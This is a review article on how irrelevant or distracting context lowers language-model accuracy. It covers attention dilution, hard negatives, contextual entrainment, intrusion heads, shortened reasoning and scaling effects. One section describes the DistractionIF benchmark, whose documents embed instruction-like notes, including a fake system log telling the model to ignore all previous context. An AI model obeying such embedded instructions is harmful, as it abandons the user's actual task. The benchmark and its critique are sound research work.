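Every arrangement lowered every score. On the exams, Llama lost nearly as much with blank spaces as with essays, so the content of the essays explains little of that loss. On the number task, the essays lowered scores much more than the spaces did. Placing the evidence next to the question reduced the loss from blank spaces in seven of the eight rows, so distance also matters, but losses of 7 to 20 points remained.

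In one example, a problem sets x1 to 100 and x2 equal to x1, then asks for x3, which is x2 plus 46. After 25,000 spaces, a model correctly wrote that x2 is 100, but then wrote that it couldn't find x3 because it didn't have the value of x2.

Du and colleagues checked whether models could still find the evidence by asking them, in separate runs, to copy it word for word. Llama copied 97% of the exam problems exactly, both without filler and with 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, yet its accuracy at answering them fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. But Mistral's rate of exact copying on the exams fell by 28.9 percentage points at the same length, which is close to the limit of its context window.

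The copying test shows that a model can find the evidence when told to look for it, but not that it did so when only asked for an answer. Mistral's arithmetic score with 26,250 tokens of essays rose from 35.5% to 66.7% when it first copied out the evidence and then solved the problem from that copy in a fresh, short context. This could be because length hampers reasoning, or because the model hadn't been using the evidence properly until the instructions drew attention to it.

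Length alone did much less harm to GPT-4o. With 30,000 blank spaces, it lost 7.0 points in arithmetic, 3.1 in programming, 1.0 on the exams and nothing on the number task. The paper's results for Claude are doubtful because it reports identical figures for two different tasks. Zhang and colleagues' pseudo-words, which also carried no information, barely changed GPT-5.5's average score at 10,000 tokens. The evidence of serious harm from length alone therefore comes mainly from two small models.

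### Finding is not the same as reasoning

Two widely used tests, MRCR and GraphWalks, require more than finding one sentence. MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) uses a long conversation full of similar requests. For example, a user might ask for a poem about rain four times, with requests for rain stories and snow poems in between, and then ask the model to reproduce the third rain poem. The other rain poems are hard negatives, so searching for "rain" isn't enough. The model has to find all the rain poems, keep track of their order and tell them apart, as Xu and colleagues explain for a training task they based on MRCR. But MRCR is still a retrieval test, because the answer is already in the conversation.

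GraphWalks lists one-way links between points and asks the model to search outwards from one of them. The test labels points with long strings of characters, but this example uses letters. If the links are A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E and F→A, the points two steps from A are D and E. The input doesn't state this answer, so the model has to find the links from A and then the links from B and C, without following F→A backwards. Longer inputs contain larger graphs, which makes the search harder, so, as Chroma notes, a lower score on a longer GraphWalks problem can't be attributed to length alone.

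A model can pass a retrieval test and still reason badly over a text of the same length, partly because the chance of missing a fact grows with the number of facts needed. If an answer depends on ten facts and the model has an independent 95% chance of finding each, it will find all ten only about 60% of the time, and it must still combine them correctly.

Training results also suggest that these abilities are partly separate. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 billion, 8 billion and 30 billion parameters to retrieve facts, combine evidence and do mathematics in long contexts. The models' average scores on seven long-context tests rose by 7.2, 3.2 and 6.4 points respectively, but their scores on one of those tests, GraphWalks, changed by only +1.1, −1.3 and +1.8 points.

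### Web agents with unrelated tasks in their history

An agent's context fills up with its own earlier work, much of it irrelevant to the current task. In *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) split each of 56 tasks on live websites into two parts, so that the second depended on the first. For example, an agent might look for hotels near an airport and later have to find restaurants near "that airport". Between the two parts, they inserted records of unrelated tasks until the context reached a set length, from 25,000 to 150,000 tokens.

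With no unrelated tasks, the agents completed roughly 40% to 50% of the second parts. At 150,000 tokens, success fell from 46.2% to 21.2% for OpenAI's o4-mini and from 44.4% to 2.7% for GPT-4.1. Length was not the only change, because the agent also started on the web page where the last unrelated task had ended and had to work out that it was on the wrong site and go back.

The table shows how the agents failed, as a percentage of all runs. The first three columns of figures and the last two come from separate breakdowns that imply different success rates (34% and 22% for o4-mini), so the figures are only a rough guide. For Llama 4, the last two columns cover only contexts of up to 75,000 tokens.

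| Model | Stuck in a loop | Ran out of steps without looping | Stopped too early | Didn't return to the right site | Returned but still failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 16.7 | 35.0 | 16.4 | 48.0 | 26.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.3 | 32.7 | 6.9 | 72.0 | 21.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21.2 | 40.0 | 11.6 | 40.0 | 42.9 |
| o4-mini | 43.2 | 19.4 | 2.7 | 40.9 | 37.4 |

Agents in loops usually repeated the same useless action until they ran out of steps, even though their instructions told them to try something else. Most agents that didn't return to the right site had lost the objective and carried on with the last unrelated task. After a search for restaurants on Yelp, for instance, an agent that should have been looking for a theme park's map kept looking for restaurants. In the most extreme case, an agent declared success because it believed its job was the unrelated task, which was already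 finished.

Other agents remembered the objective but missed a constraint. One had to find cruises from Miami to the Bahamas on a cruise line's website. It went back to the right website, searched for cruises without specifying the route, and stopped. Even when o4-mini returned to the right website, it completed the task only 37% of the time.

### Dense tool output and long dialogue

*AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models understand the log of an agent's work. The log records a guessing game in which the player must identify a hidden Pokémon. After each wrong guess, the game compares the guess with the hidden Pokémon attribute by attribute. A search tool lists Pokémon with chosen attributes. A simple program plays the game, and the models then answer questions about the log, so the benchmark doesn't test how well they choose actions.

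The logs run from 32,000 to 4 million tokens. Grok 4.1 still averaged above 50% at 2 million tokens, while at 1 million Gemini 2.5 Flash fell below 40% and GPT-4.1 below 30%. Some of the success on shorter logs may have come from familiarity with Pokémon. GPT-4.1 scored roughly 30% to 40% on shorter logs when deducing the hidden Pokémon, but when Fang and colleagues replaced all names and attributes with codes, almost every model scored close to zero.

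Longer logs also contain more to keep track of, so these declines don't isolate the effect of length. *LOCA-bench* (2026) addresses this problem for agents that take actions. It keeps the task the same but enlarges the environment, for example by adding courses to a simulated university system.

Fang and colleagues also compared two log formats of similar total length. In one, the tool returns only the Pokémon that match every requested attribute, so the log has hundreds of short turns. In the other, the tool returns a full list for each attribute, so the log has fewer turns but much longer tool outputs. The table shows GPT-4.1's accuracy at 128,000 tokens and an estimate of how much text a model must go through to collect the evidence for one question.

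| Log format | Where the answer is | Text to go through (tokens) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many short turns | Game's replies | 2,044 | 47.3% |
| Many short turns | Tool output | 3,041 | 36.0% |
| Fewer, longer turns | Game's replies | 536 | 68.2% |
| Fewer, longer turns | Tool output | 11,440 | 25.3% |

Fang and colleagues conclude that dense tool output is harder for models than long dialogue, which is true when the answer is in the tool output. When the answer was in the game's replies, GPT-4.1 did much better with the dense format, even though the tool output was then irrelevant. Large blocks of irrelevant output apparently did less harm than spreading the evidence over hundreds of turns. Accuracy falls steadily as the amount of text to go through rises, but the table has only four averages. Questions about tool output also require different operations from questions about the game's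 replies, so some of the difference may come from the questions.

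## Why does text with no bearing on the answer change the answer?

A language model processes all the text in its context through the same calculation, called attention, with no separate step to remove irrelevant text first. Irrelevant text can take weight away from the relevant text, make its own words more likely to appear in the answer, or weaken the model's support for the right answer. It can also make a reasoning model stop checking its work too early.

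### How attention works

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Attention is the part of each layer that moves information from one token's position to another. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, set out the standard formulas. Each attention head, the unit that does this work, goes through three steps:

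1. It computes a query for the current position and a key for that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the higher that position's score.
2. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one. This step, the softmax, raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total.
3. It computes a value for each position, which holds the content to pass on. It multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the results and writes the sum into the current position's list of numbers.

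If "Germany" scores 3, "computers" 1 and "are" 0, softmax gives them weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. A softmax weight is never exactly zero, so irrelevant words always reduce the weight left for the other words.

Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that appears in many of these studies, has 32 layers with 32 heads each. After the last layer, the model uses the numbers at the final position to give every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A second softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

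### Dilution

Suppose one relevant token has an attention score of s and n irrelevant tokens all score 0. Since e⁰ is 1, the relevant token's weight is

weight = eˢ / (eˢ + n)

| Irrelevant tokens (n) | Weight of the relevant token when s = 8 | Score needed for a weight of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 8.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 10.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 12.6 |

To keep the weight steady, s must grow as ln n, or by about 2.3 each time the irrelevant text becomes ten times longer. Bansal and colleagues prove a more general version for irrelevant tokens with different scores. They also show that writing more reasoning doesn't necessarily help, because a new token can carry over only as much of the evidence as its attention weight allows. Extra reasoning helps if one of its steps attends to the evidence properly. Copying out the evidence first may be such a step. It nearly doubled Mistral-7B's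 arithmetic score in Du and colleagues' tests.

This calculation is a simplification. A trained model has many heads and can sharpen its scores, giving relevant tokens a larger lead than the example assumes. But real scores also vary, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that a longer text is more likely to contain an irrelevant token that scores highly by chance. If irrelevant scores followed a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, the highest of 1,000 would typically be about 6.5. The highest of 100,000 would typically be about 8.8, which is above the relevant token's 8. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) treats these chance high scores as a separate cause of failure from dilution.

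Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured dilution in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which they trained on collections of 256 documents to name the one that answers a question. On one set of web search questions, its accuracy fell from 95.8% with 500 documents to 0.2% with 10,000, or about a million tokens. As the collection grew, the relevant document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. The size of the output barely changed, so content from other documents had replaced the relevant content. Individual heads still ranked the right document first more often than the model named it, which suggests that the model found some of the information and then lost it in the mixture.

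### Why hard negatives do more damage

Many of the other documents in that experiment were hard negatives, which compete for attention much more strongly than filler. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) kept the context at a fixed length and replaced a growing share of the filler with hard negatives. The first replacements caused most of the damage. With Qwen2.5-7B and a 128,000-token context, the first 10% of hard negatives caused 58% of the total drop in performance on one set of questions.

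They then measured attention scores in the few Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct heads that do most to find relevant passages. The relevant passage outscored filler by 7 to 10 points but hard negatives by only 2 to 3. Hard negatives outscored filler by 5.83 points on average, so a hard-negative token gets about e^5.83, or 340, times the weight of a filler token.

The toy model shows why the first few irrelevant tokens to gain weight matter most. If 100 of the 1,000 irrelevant tokens had 340 times the weight of the others, the relevant token's weight would fall from 0.75 to 0.08. Giving the other 900 the same weight would lower it only a little further, to 0.01.

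The factor of 340 is rough. Gao and colleagues averaged the scores within each passage, which hides any single word with a very high score. Their filler was a few repeated sentences about grass and sky, and ordinary unrelated prose might score higher. The difference between the leads also shrank from 8.0 to 4.1 as the share of hard negatives rose from 1% to 90%.

### Contextual entrainment

Irrelevant text can interfere even when the model is answering from memory and there is no evidence in the context to dilute. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that any token in the context becomes more likely to appear in the answer, an effect they call contextual entrainment. For example, putting the single word "Asia" before a question about which continent Greece is on makes "Asia" a more likely answer. Even randomly chosen words had this effect. Without the added context,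 the distracting tokens they studied typically had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, and adding it could raise these by a factor of 10 to 100.

Meaning affects the size of the increase. False statements such as "Japan is in Africa" promoted their own words more than true ones did. Some context helped without containing the answer. Llama-3.1-8B favoured "love" and "football" as completions of "In Argentina, people speak the language of", but adding a sentence about Russian being spoken in Russia moved it towards "Spanish".

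Niu and colleagues also searched for the smallest group of heads whose removal would suppress entrainment. For questions about capital cities, that group was 36 of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads. Distracting context raised the wrong capital's average rank among possible next tokens from 1,757th to about 38th, and switching off the 36 heads lowered it to 1,290th. The right capital's average rank stayed at 1.00, so entrainment almost never changed the model's first choice in this test. It is more likely to do so when the model is nearly undecided, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that irrelevant text tended to affect a model more on questions where it was already unsure.

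The search found different heads for different kinds of question, so Niu and colleagues concluded that the heads are specific to the task. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) tested 19 kinds of relation in the same model and found that the heads overlapped considerably. Switching off one shared set of 80 heads worked about as well on average as switching off 80 heads chosen for each relation. Switching off either set more than reversed the distractor's effect.

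### The intrusion pathway

Entrainment explains why "computers" becomes more likely after the sentence "Computers are useful", but not why the right answer's own logit falls. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja and colleagues found that adding this sentence before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the logit for "Berlin" by 1.1, which cuts its odds by about two-thirds against any token whose logit stays the same. A longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3, and the single word "Calculator" by only 0.2.

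They first checked whether the model had lost information about Germany. Each layer contains an MLP, a component that processes each position separately and adds associated information there. It adds facts related to Germany at "Germany" and words related to computing at "Computers". The added sentence left the information at "Germany" effectively unchanged, so the problem had to arise later.

Next, what they call parroting heads copy words from the irrelevant sentence to the final position, where the model predicts the answer. Some copying in language models depends on a repeated pattern. If B followed A earlier in the text, the model tends to predict B when A appears again. Parroting doesn't require a repeated pattern, although it is weaker without one.

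Other heads, called relational readers, attend to the kind of word that the question requires. They gave about 1% of their attention to unrelated text, compared with 19% to 27% to the right answer when the context contained it. But they also attended strongly to any word of the right type, such as "Madrid", even in a sentence that wasn't about capitals. A sentence about computers would draw little of their attention, but a hard negative that names another city could draw more.

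Kukreja and colleagues then replaced the final-position outputs of the attention heads in the middle third of the layers with their outputs from a run without the irrelevant text. In four of the five models, this restored 41% to 90% of the lost support for the right answer. It didn't work in Qwen2.5-7B, where short irrelevant sentences had raised the right answer's logit. The replacement also removed at least a third of the benefit of helpful context, so it would be a poor remedy.

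To find a narrower target, they gave each head an intrusion score:

intrusion score = average of (attention to the irrelevant text × fall in the head's support for the right answer)

If a head gives 20% of its attention to the irrelevant sentence and its contribution to the logit for "Berlin" falls from 0.5 to 0.2, that example scores 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06. If the contribution rises instead, the example scores zero. The highest-scoring heads are the intrusion heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, none of the top 20 were among the 36 entrainment heads that Niu and colleagues found for capital cities.

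These heads copied information from the irrelevant sentence that promoted words like "computers" but had almost no direct effect on "Berlin". Support for "Berlin" fell because the heads passed on less useful information from the rest of the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all the attention that the irrelevant sentence gained came from the marker at the start of the text, so attention moving away from the question doesn't fully explain the loss. The largest loss of support came from the final position, whose contents earlier layers had already changed. Neutral filler of the same length caused much of the same loss, so some of it comes from adding any text at all.

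The effect on the right answer stopped growing at about 50 tokens of irrelevant text, whereas dilution should keep growing with length. The intrusion pathway therefore better explains the harm from a single sentence, and dilution better explains the harm in very long contexts.

### Masking ten heads

Kukreja and colleagues also blocked about ten intrusion heads, 1% of the total, from reading the context at the final position. They excluded heads that also retrieve useful evidence. For comparison, they replaced the whole internal state at the final position, in one late layer, with the state from a run without the distractor. This replacement is an oracle, because it requires knowing in advance which text is irrelevant.

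The table shows how much of the lost accuracy each method recovered in models of about 7 billion parameters. HotpotQA's questions require two passages, and PubMedQA's are about medical abstracts.

| Test | About ten heads masked | Top 20 masked, including useful readers | Oracle replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC | 57.3% | 28.8% | 96.7% |
| GSM-IC | 58.5% | 27.8% | 108.8% |
| HotpotQA | 48.5% | 29.5% | 85.5% |
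| PubMedQA | 63.3% | 35.9% | 99.3% |
| Mean | 56.9% | 30.5% | 97.6% |

On GSM-IC, irrelevant sentences lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 64% to 47%, and masking ten attention heads raised it to 59%. Masking the same heads helped on all four tests, even though Kukreja and colleagues had chosen them using simple factual questions.

The oracle result is less impressive than it looks because, in Llama-3.1-8B, the replacement happens at layer 30 of 32, which is close to inserting the answer the model would have given without the distractor. The mean recovery for masking may also be slightly high, because a second calculation in the paper's appendix gives 45% recovery on PubMedQA.

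It is also unclear why masking works. On the factual questions, masking ten attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B raised the right answer's logit by only about 0.01, while short irrelevant sentences had lowered it by 1.45. The much larger gains on arithmetic and reading questions may therefore come from some other change.

Nobody has shown that the mask would help a frontier reasoning model. The main tests used small base models, which are not trained to follow instructions or reason at length. Kukreja and colleagues tried the oracle replacement, but not the mask, on models as large as 72 billion parameters. In an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, masking ten heads slightly lowered support for the right answer when the irrelevant text was long.

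### Shorter reasoning

Newer models that reason before answering can also reason less when given irrelevant text. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) placed 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare, labelled as old data, before olympiad mathematics problems. All five models wrote less reasoning and got fewer answers right.

| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens alone | Reasoning tokens after Shakespeare | Reduction in reasoning |
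|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 | 43% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 | 32% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 | 14% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 | 21% |

Shorter reasoning doesn't always lower accuracy much. Gemini 3 Flash Preview's reasoning shrank the most, by 74%, when it answered a GPQA-Diamond science question after an unrelated one, but its accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. On the same test, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6% after the Shakespeare text. It lost only two or three points there with the shorter random texts that Zhang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues used.

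The plays didn't seem to confuse the models. Qwen3-32B's reasoning on easier problems occasionally included a remark that *Coriolanus* was irrelevant, then continued with the problem. The model reached its first possible answer 12% sooner than without the plays, but its reasoning after that point, where models usually check their work, was 36% shorter.

To test whether the context itself was responsible, Rodionov and colleagues cut the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning and had the model continue. The model ended its reasoning within 64 tokens 21% of the time with no irrelevant text in the context, and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of it. With the irrelevant text, it also wrote "wait" less than half as often and gave the same partial solutions higher confidence ratings.

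The reduction in checking explains only part of the fall in accuracy. When Rodionov and colleagues added an instruction to check everything again, Gemma 4 31B's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the plays still in the context and to 71.8% with them removed. The model checked more in both cases, but the irrelevant text made the checking less effective. The researchers don't identify the internal mechanism, so it is unknown whether dilution or intrusion heads play any part.

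### Are any of these limits permanent?

Dilution is unavoidable only if a model uses an ordinary softmax over the whole context and its scores can't grow with length. Gollapudi and colleagues changed both conditions by multiplying attention scores by the logarithm of the number of documents and letting some layers read only selected documents. Accuracy with 10,000 documents rose from 0.2% to 20.0%, close to the 20.2% of a conventional search model of the same size. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces the softmax with a function that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero, so adding more such tokens need not dilute the rest.

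Sharpening the scores of an already trained model is less promising. When Gao and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy fell regardless of the share of hard negatives, probably because the model had learned to work with the original weights. Sharpening also can't help when a hard negative scores higher than the evidence. In that case, the model has to get better at judging relevance, and none of these studies establishes a limit on how much it can improve.

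How much irrelevant text shortens a model's reasoning seems to depend partly on training. Rodionov and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think-SFT, a small open reasoning model, on examples with irrelevant text added. Afterward, its reasoning was almost the same length with and without such text, but irrelevant text still lowered its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 96.1% to 93.8%.

Making models larger may not eliminate entrainment. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) compared Cerebras-GPT models from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. With false statements, the boost to the distracting word's logit fell from 9.69 in the smallest model to 2.30 in the largest. With random words, it rose from 0.82 to 1.97. These are old base models, but *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that size had mixed effects in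 20 models from four families, including Qwen3 and Gemma-3. Larger models were less likely to repeat a sentence from the context, but text on a similar topic distracted them more.

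## Do larger models and longer thinking help?

Larger models are generally better at ignoring irrelevant documents and chats, but in one model family they were worse at ignoring stray instructions. Some thinking before answering usually makes a model's answers more stable, though more thinking isn't always better. The evidence on thinking is harder to interpret because the same thing can make an answer both long and wrong.

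### Stray instructions in a document

The main evidence that larger models aren't better at ignoring distractions comes from DistractionIF, a benchmark that Su and colleagues released in May 2026. Each item gives the model one task to do on a document, such as translating it or extracting information. The document contains three notes that resemble instructions and are worded like the remarks people leave in emails, drafts and logs. The notes are drawn from more than 40 types.

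In one item, the user asks for the names, places, times and events in an email about a server failure. The comments under the incident log include a request for lines of at most 15 characters, a reminder to programmers to follow a Python style guide, and a manager's request for a numbered list for the weekly report. The writers were addressing their colleagues, so the model should ignore these comments and extract details such as the engineer on call, David Chen, and the data centre in Virginia.

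GPT-4o grades each answer on five yes-or-no criteria: whether the model completed the task, whether it ignored each of the three notes, and whether the format is right. An answer passes only if it meets all five.

With thinking switched off, the average pass rate fell from 65.97% for Qwen3-0.6B to 37.6% for Qwen3-235B. It fell whether the task came in the same message as the document, in a separate message, or in the system prompt, which holds a model's standing instructions. Qwen3-8B averaged about 59%, so most of the decline seems to occur above that size. Responses had to meet all five criteria to pass, which magnifies the gap. If the criteria were independent and equally hard, the smallest model would have met each one 92% of the time and the largest 82%.

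### Do abler models read too much into notes?

Su and colleagues call the problem over-interpretation. They suggest that a small model treats the whole document as plain text, while a larger model distinguishes the body from comments about it and then takes the comments as instructions.

They support this with perplexity, a measure of how predictable a model finds a text:

perplexity = e^(−average log-probability per token)

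The researchers took 131 items on which Qwen3-235B had failed every criterion. They measured the perplexity of six smaller Qwen3 models on the correct answers, which Gemini 3 Pro had written, and on Qwen3-235B's distracted answers. A perplexity of 4 means the model gave each token a probability of about one in four, on average. The ratio is the perplexity on the distracted answers divided by the perplexity on the correct ones, so a high ratio means the model gives the distracted answers a much lower probability.

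| Model | Perplexity of correct answers | Perplexity of distracted answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5.33 | 11.96 | 2.24 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.98 | 15.27 | 2.55 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.85 | 8.77 | 1.81 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.00 | 5.80 | 1.45 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.37 | 4.46 | 1.32 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.85 | 3.69 | 1.30 |

The ratio falls steadily from 1.7 billion parameters upwards, though even the 32B model assigned a higher probability to the correct answers on average. The fall fits the account but is weak evidence for it, because the distracted answers came from the largest Qwen3 model, Qwen3-235B, and the correct ones came from another developer's model. A 32B Qwen3 model probably writes more like Qwen3-235B than a 0.6B one does, so it would predict that model's text better even if it were no more likely to follow notes. Larger models also predict most text better, and perplexity can't go below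 1, so the ratio tends to shrink anyway. A fairer test would score correct and distracted answers that both came from Qwen3-235B.

The pass rates may also be biased, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote the documents, the correct answers and the grading criteria, and was one of the models tested. Su and colleagues checked every item's criteria by hand and corrected minor mismatches in about 2% of the items. Using Gemini this way might inflate its own score, but it wouldn't obviously cause a decline within the Qwen3 family.

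The lack of a matching version without the notes is a more serious problem. A model that numbers its lists out of habit would probably fail the server-failure item even if it ignored the manager's comment. If larger models format their answers more elaborately, some of their failures may reflect habit rather than distraction. Some of the notes, such as a fake system log with an instruction to ignore all previous context, also resemble attacks more than office clutter.

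The size trend comes from a single family, and its largest model also has a different architecture from the small ones. Frontier proprietary models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, generally did better, though none was completely unaffected by the notes. Their developers don't publish their sizes, but the results show that a highly capable model doesn't have to do as badly as Qwen3-235B. Extra training also made Qwen3-8B less affected by the notes without changing its size.

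### Size with other kinds of distractor

Lee and colleagues found the opposite trend in the same family. They tested Qwen3 models from 0.6 billion (0.6B) to 32B parameters with random documents, unrelated chats and hard negatives, and larger models lost less performance with all three. The biggest improvement came between 4B and 8B, while the 14B and 32B models did almost equally well.

These results can both be right. Larger models tend to be better at judging whether a passage helps answer the question, which a model must do to resist a hard negative. Resisting a stray instruction requires recognising whom the instruction is for, and understanding the instruction better doesn't guarantee this. The settings also differed, as Lee and colleagues studied models that reason before answering, while the decline on DistractionIF occurred with thinking off. Larger models have also sometimes recovered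 worse than small ones from irrelevant thoughts inserted into their reasoning.

Training can make a model of the same size more accurate overall but more easily distracted on some questions. Zhang and colleagues compared two small open models with the versions their developers had trained further for use as assistants. This training raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma 4 12B on MMLU from 58.5% to 78.5%, but the average loss from irrelevant text on the tenth of questions it affected most also rose, from 24.5 to 40.7 points. For Qwen3.5-9B, this loss rose from 13.7 to 21.3 points while accuracy barely changed.

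*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examines models that process images as well as text. Smaller models beat larger ones in a minority of comparisons, mainly on tasks involving spatial reasoning across several images, visual perception and some scientific subjects. Plausible wrong answer options are one suggested cause, though the study doesn't separate their effect from that of other causes. In 375 such cases, the smaller model's typical lead disappeared when the models reasoned step by step, but the smaller model stayed clearly ahead in 96. Some of this change may be due to chance, because the researchers had selected cases where the larger model did worse.

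### Thinking too long about a simple question

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which models do worse when they think for longer. The answer to their simplest questions is always 2. For example, a model might read that you have an apple and an orange, followed by up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and then have to say how many fruits you have. In another version, fragments of Python code replace the probabilities. The researchers wrote 2,500 questions of each kind.

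The researchers varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In the first, they told Claude and open models roughly how many tokens to think for and instructed them to use the full amount, while they ran OpenAI's models at the low, medium and high reasoning settings. In the second, they let the models choose how long to think and collected five answers to each question. They ranked each question's five answers by reasoning length, then compared accuracy at each rank across all questions, from the shortest to the longest.

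The table shows how accuracy changed as reasoning grew longer. It includes a set of logic puzzles in which the model uses clues to work out which person has which attributes. Most of the puzzles contain irrelevant clues.

| Task | Length | Claude Opus 4 | OpenAI o3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, with probabilities | Set budget | Nearly 100% to 85–90% | Stable | No clear trend |
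| Counting, with probabilities | Free choice | Nearly 100% to 85–90% | Slight fall | 70% to 30% with five distractors |
| Counting, with code | Set budget | Nearly 100% to about 80% | Rise | No clear trend |
| Counting, with code | Free choice | Smaller fall | Mixed | No clear trend |
| Logic puzzles | Set budget | Rise overall, with a dip | No clear trend | No clear trend |
| Logic puzzles | Free choice | Fall | Fall | Fall |

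In their written reasoning, models often began with the irrelevant details, considered the simple answer, then returned to the details and got the answer wrong. They also often tried to use everything in the prompt, which is sensible on most exam questions because the information given usually matters.

o3 stayed steady partly because it wrote so little on the probability questions. When the distractor was code, OpenAI's models improved with more thinking but still scored below Opus 4, even after Opus 4's score declined.

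Models also made mistakes when a simple question resembled a famous puzzle. One such question gives the odds that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but models tried to solve the birthday paradox instead. With set reasoning budgets, adding irrelevant sentences raised accuracy on these questions, especially for o3, apparently because the extra text made the resemblance to the puzzle less obvious.

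In a more realistic task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study time predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 thought for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, which were weaker predictors. Showing it other students' habits and grades largely fixed this.

Longer thinking isn't always harmful when a problem contains irrelevant text. Gema and colleagues found no decline from longer thinking on GSM-IC, the arithmetic benchmark with one irrelevant sentence per problem, or on three ordinary arithmetic tests. Those problems take some working out, so thinking can help. Counting an apple and an orange takes almost none, and Claude models already got nearly every such question right without thinking.

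### Does long reasoning cause the errors?

Lee and colleagues applied the same ranking method to NoisyBench. Without distractors, longer answers were less accurate on the bias questions and logic puzzles but more accurate on a retrieval test and the shop's customer-service tasks. With hard negatives, longer answers were less accurate for every model and test they examined. They concluded that more reasoning hurts when the context is noisy.

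The data don't establish that longer reasoning causes errors. Difficult questions usually produce both longer reasoning and more errors. Ranking five answers to the same question by length controls for difficulty, because every question contributes one answer to each rank. But it doesn't control for differences between attempts at the same question. Suppose a model makes five attempts at a counting question that includes irrelevant probabilities. In four, it dismisses the probabilities and correctly answers 2 after 100 tokens. In the fifth, it starts calculating with them, writes 2,000 tokens and gets the answer wrong. The fifth answer is long because the model used the probabilities, so making it think longer on the other four attempts might not change those answers.

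Other results in the study suggest that distractors cause both the longer answers and the errors. The more closely a distractor resembled the question, the more tokens the models wrote and the less accurate they were. Longer distractors, however, went with slightly shorter answers. The effect of similarity also helps explain why Rodionov and colleagues found that irrelevant text shortens reasoning. A model can dismiss Shakespeare's plays in front of a mathematics problem with little reasoning, but it needs more to rule out a hard negative, which resembles the question.

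Gema and colleagues tested nine models on the logic puzzles. When the models chose how long to think, longer answers were less accurate for all nine. When the researchers set the thinking budget, four models improved with more thinking and the other five showed no clear trend. The puzzles were the same in both cases, so longer thinking alone can't explain the decline.

The counting questions are better evidence that thinking can cause errors, because all three Claude models got worse when the researchers raised the thinking budget. The instruction to use every token may have contributed, since such simple questions leave little to think about except the distractors. But with probabilities as the distractor, the Claude models also got worse when they were told they didn't have to use the whole budget. With code as the distractor, this change in the instructions reduced Opus 4's decline but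 didn't eliminate it.

### When more effort helps

Zhang and colleagues also varied reasoning effort directly and found that some thinking makes models more stable. Raising GPT-5.4's effort from none to low sharply reduced how much pseudo-words changed its answers to MMLU-Pro questions, and nearly closed the gap with GPT-5.5. Raising effort from medium to high did not further reduce either model's losses on the worst-affected tenth of questions.

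GPT-4.1 has no thinking mode, so it was asked to write out its steps instead. The table shows the effect on both measures in percentage points, corrected for chance.

| Test | Instability, direct answer | Instability, with steps | Worst-tail degradation, direct answer | Worst-tail degradation, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 4.3 | 1.3 | 19.7 | 6.4 |
| SimpleQA | 3.1 | 1.7 | 11.8 | 7.6 |

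The kinds of error explain why the benefit was smaller on SimpleQA. The researchers had a language model classify the errors that pseudo-words caused when GPT-5.4 answered without thinking. On MMLU-Pro, 62% were miscalculations, which a model can avoid by working step by step. On SimpleQA, 96% were wrong facts, and writing more doesn't supply a fact the model failed to recall. With high effort, GPT-5.4 made almost no miscalculations, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

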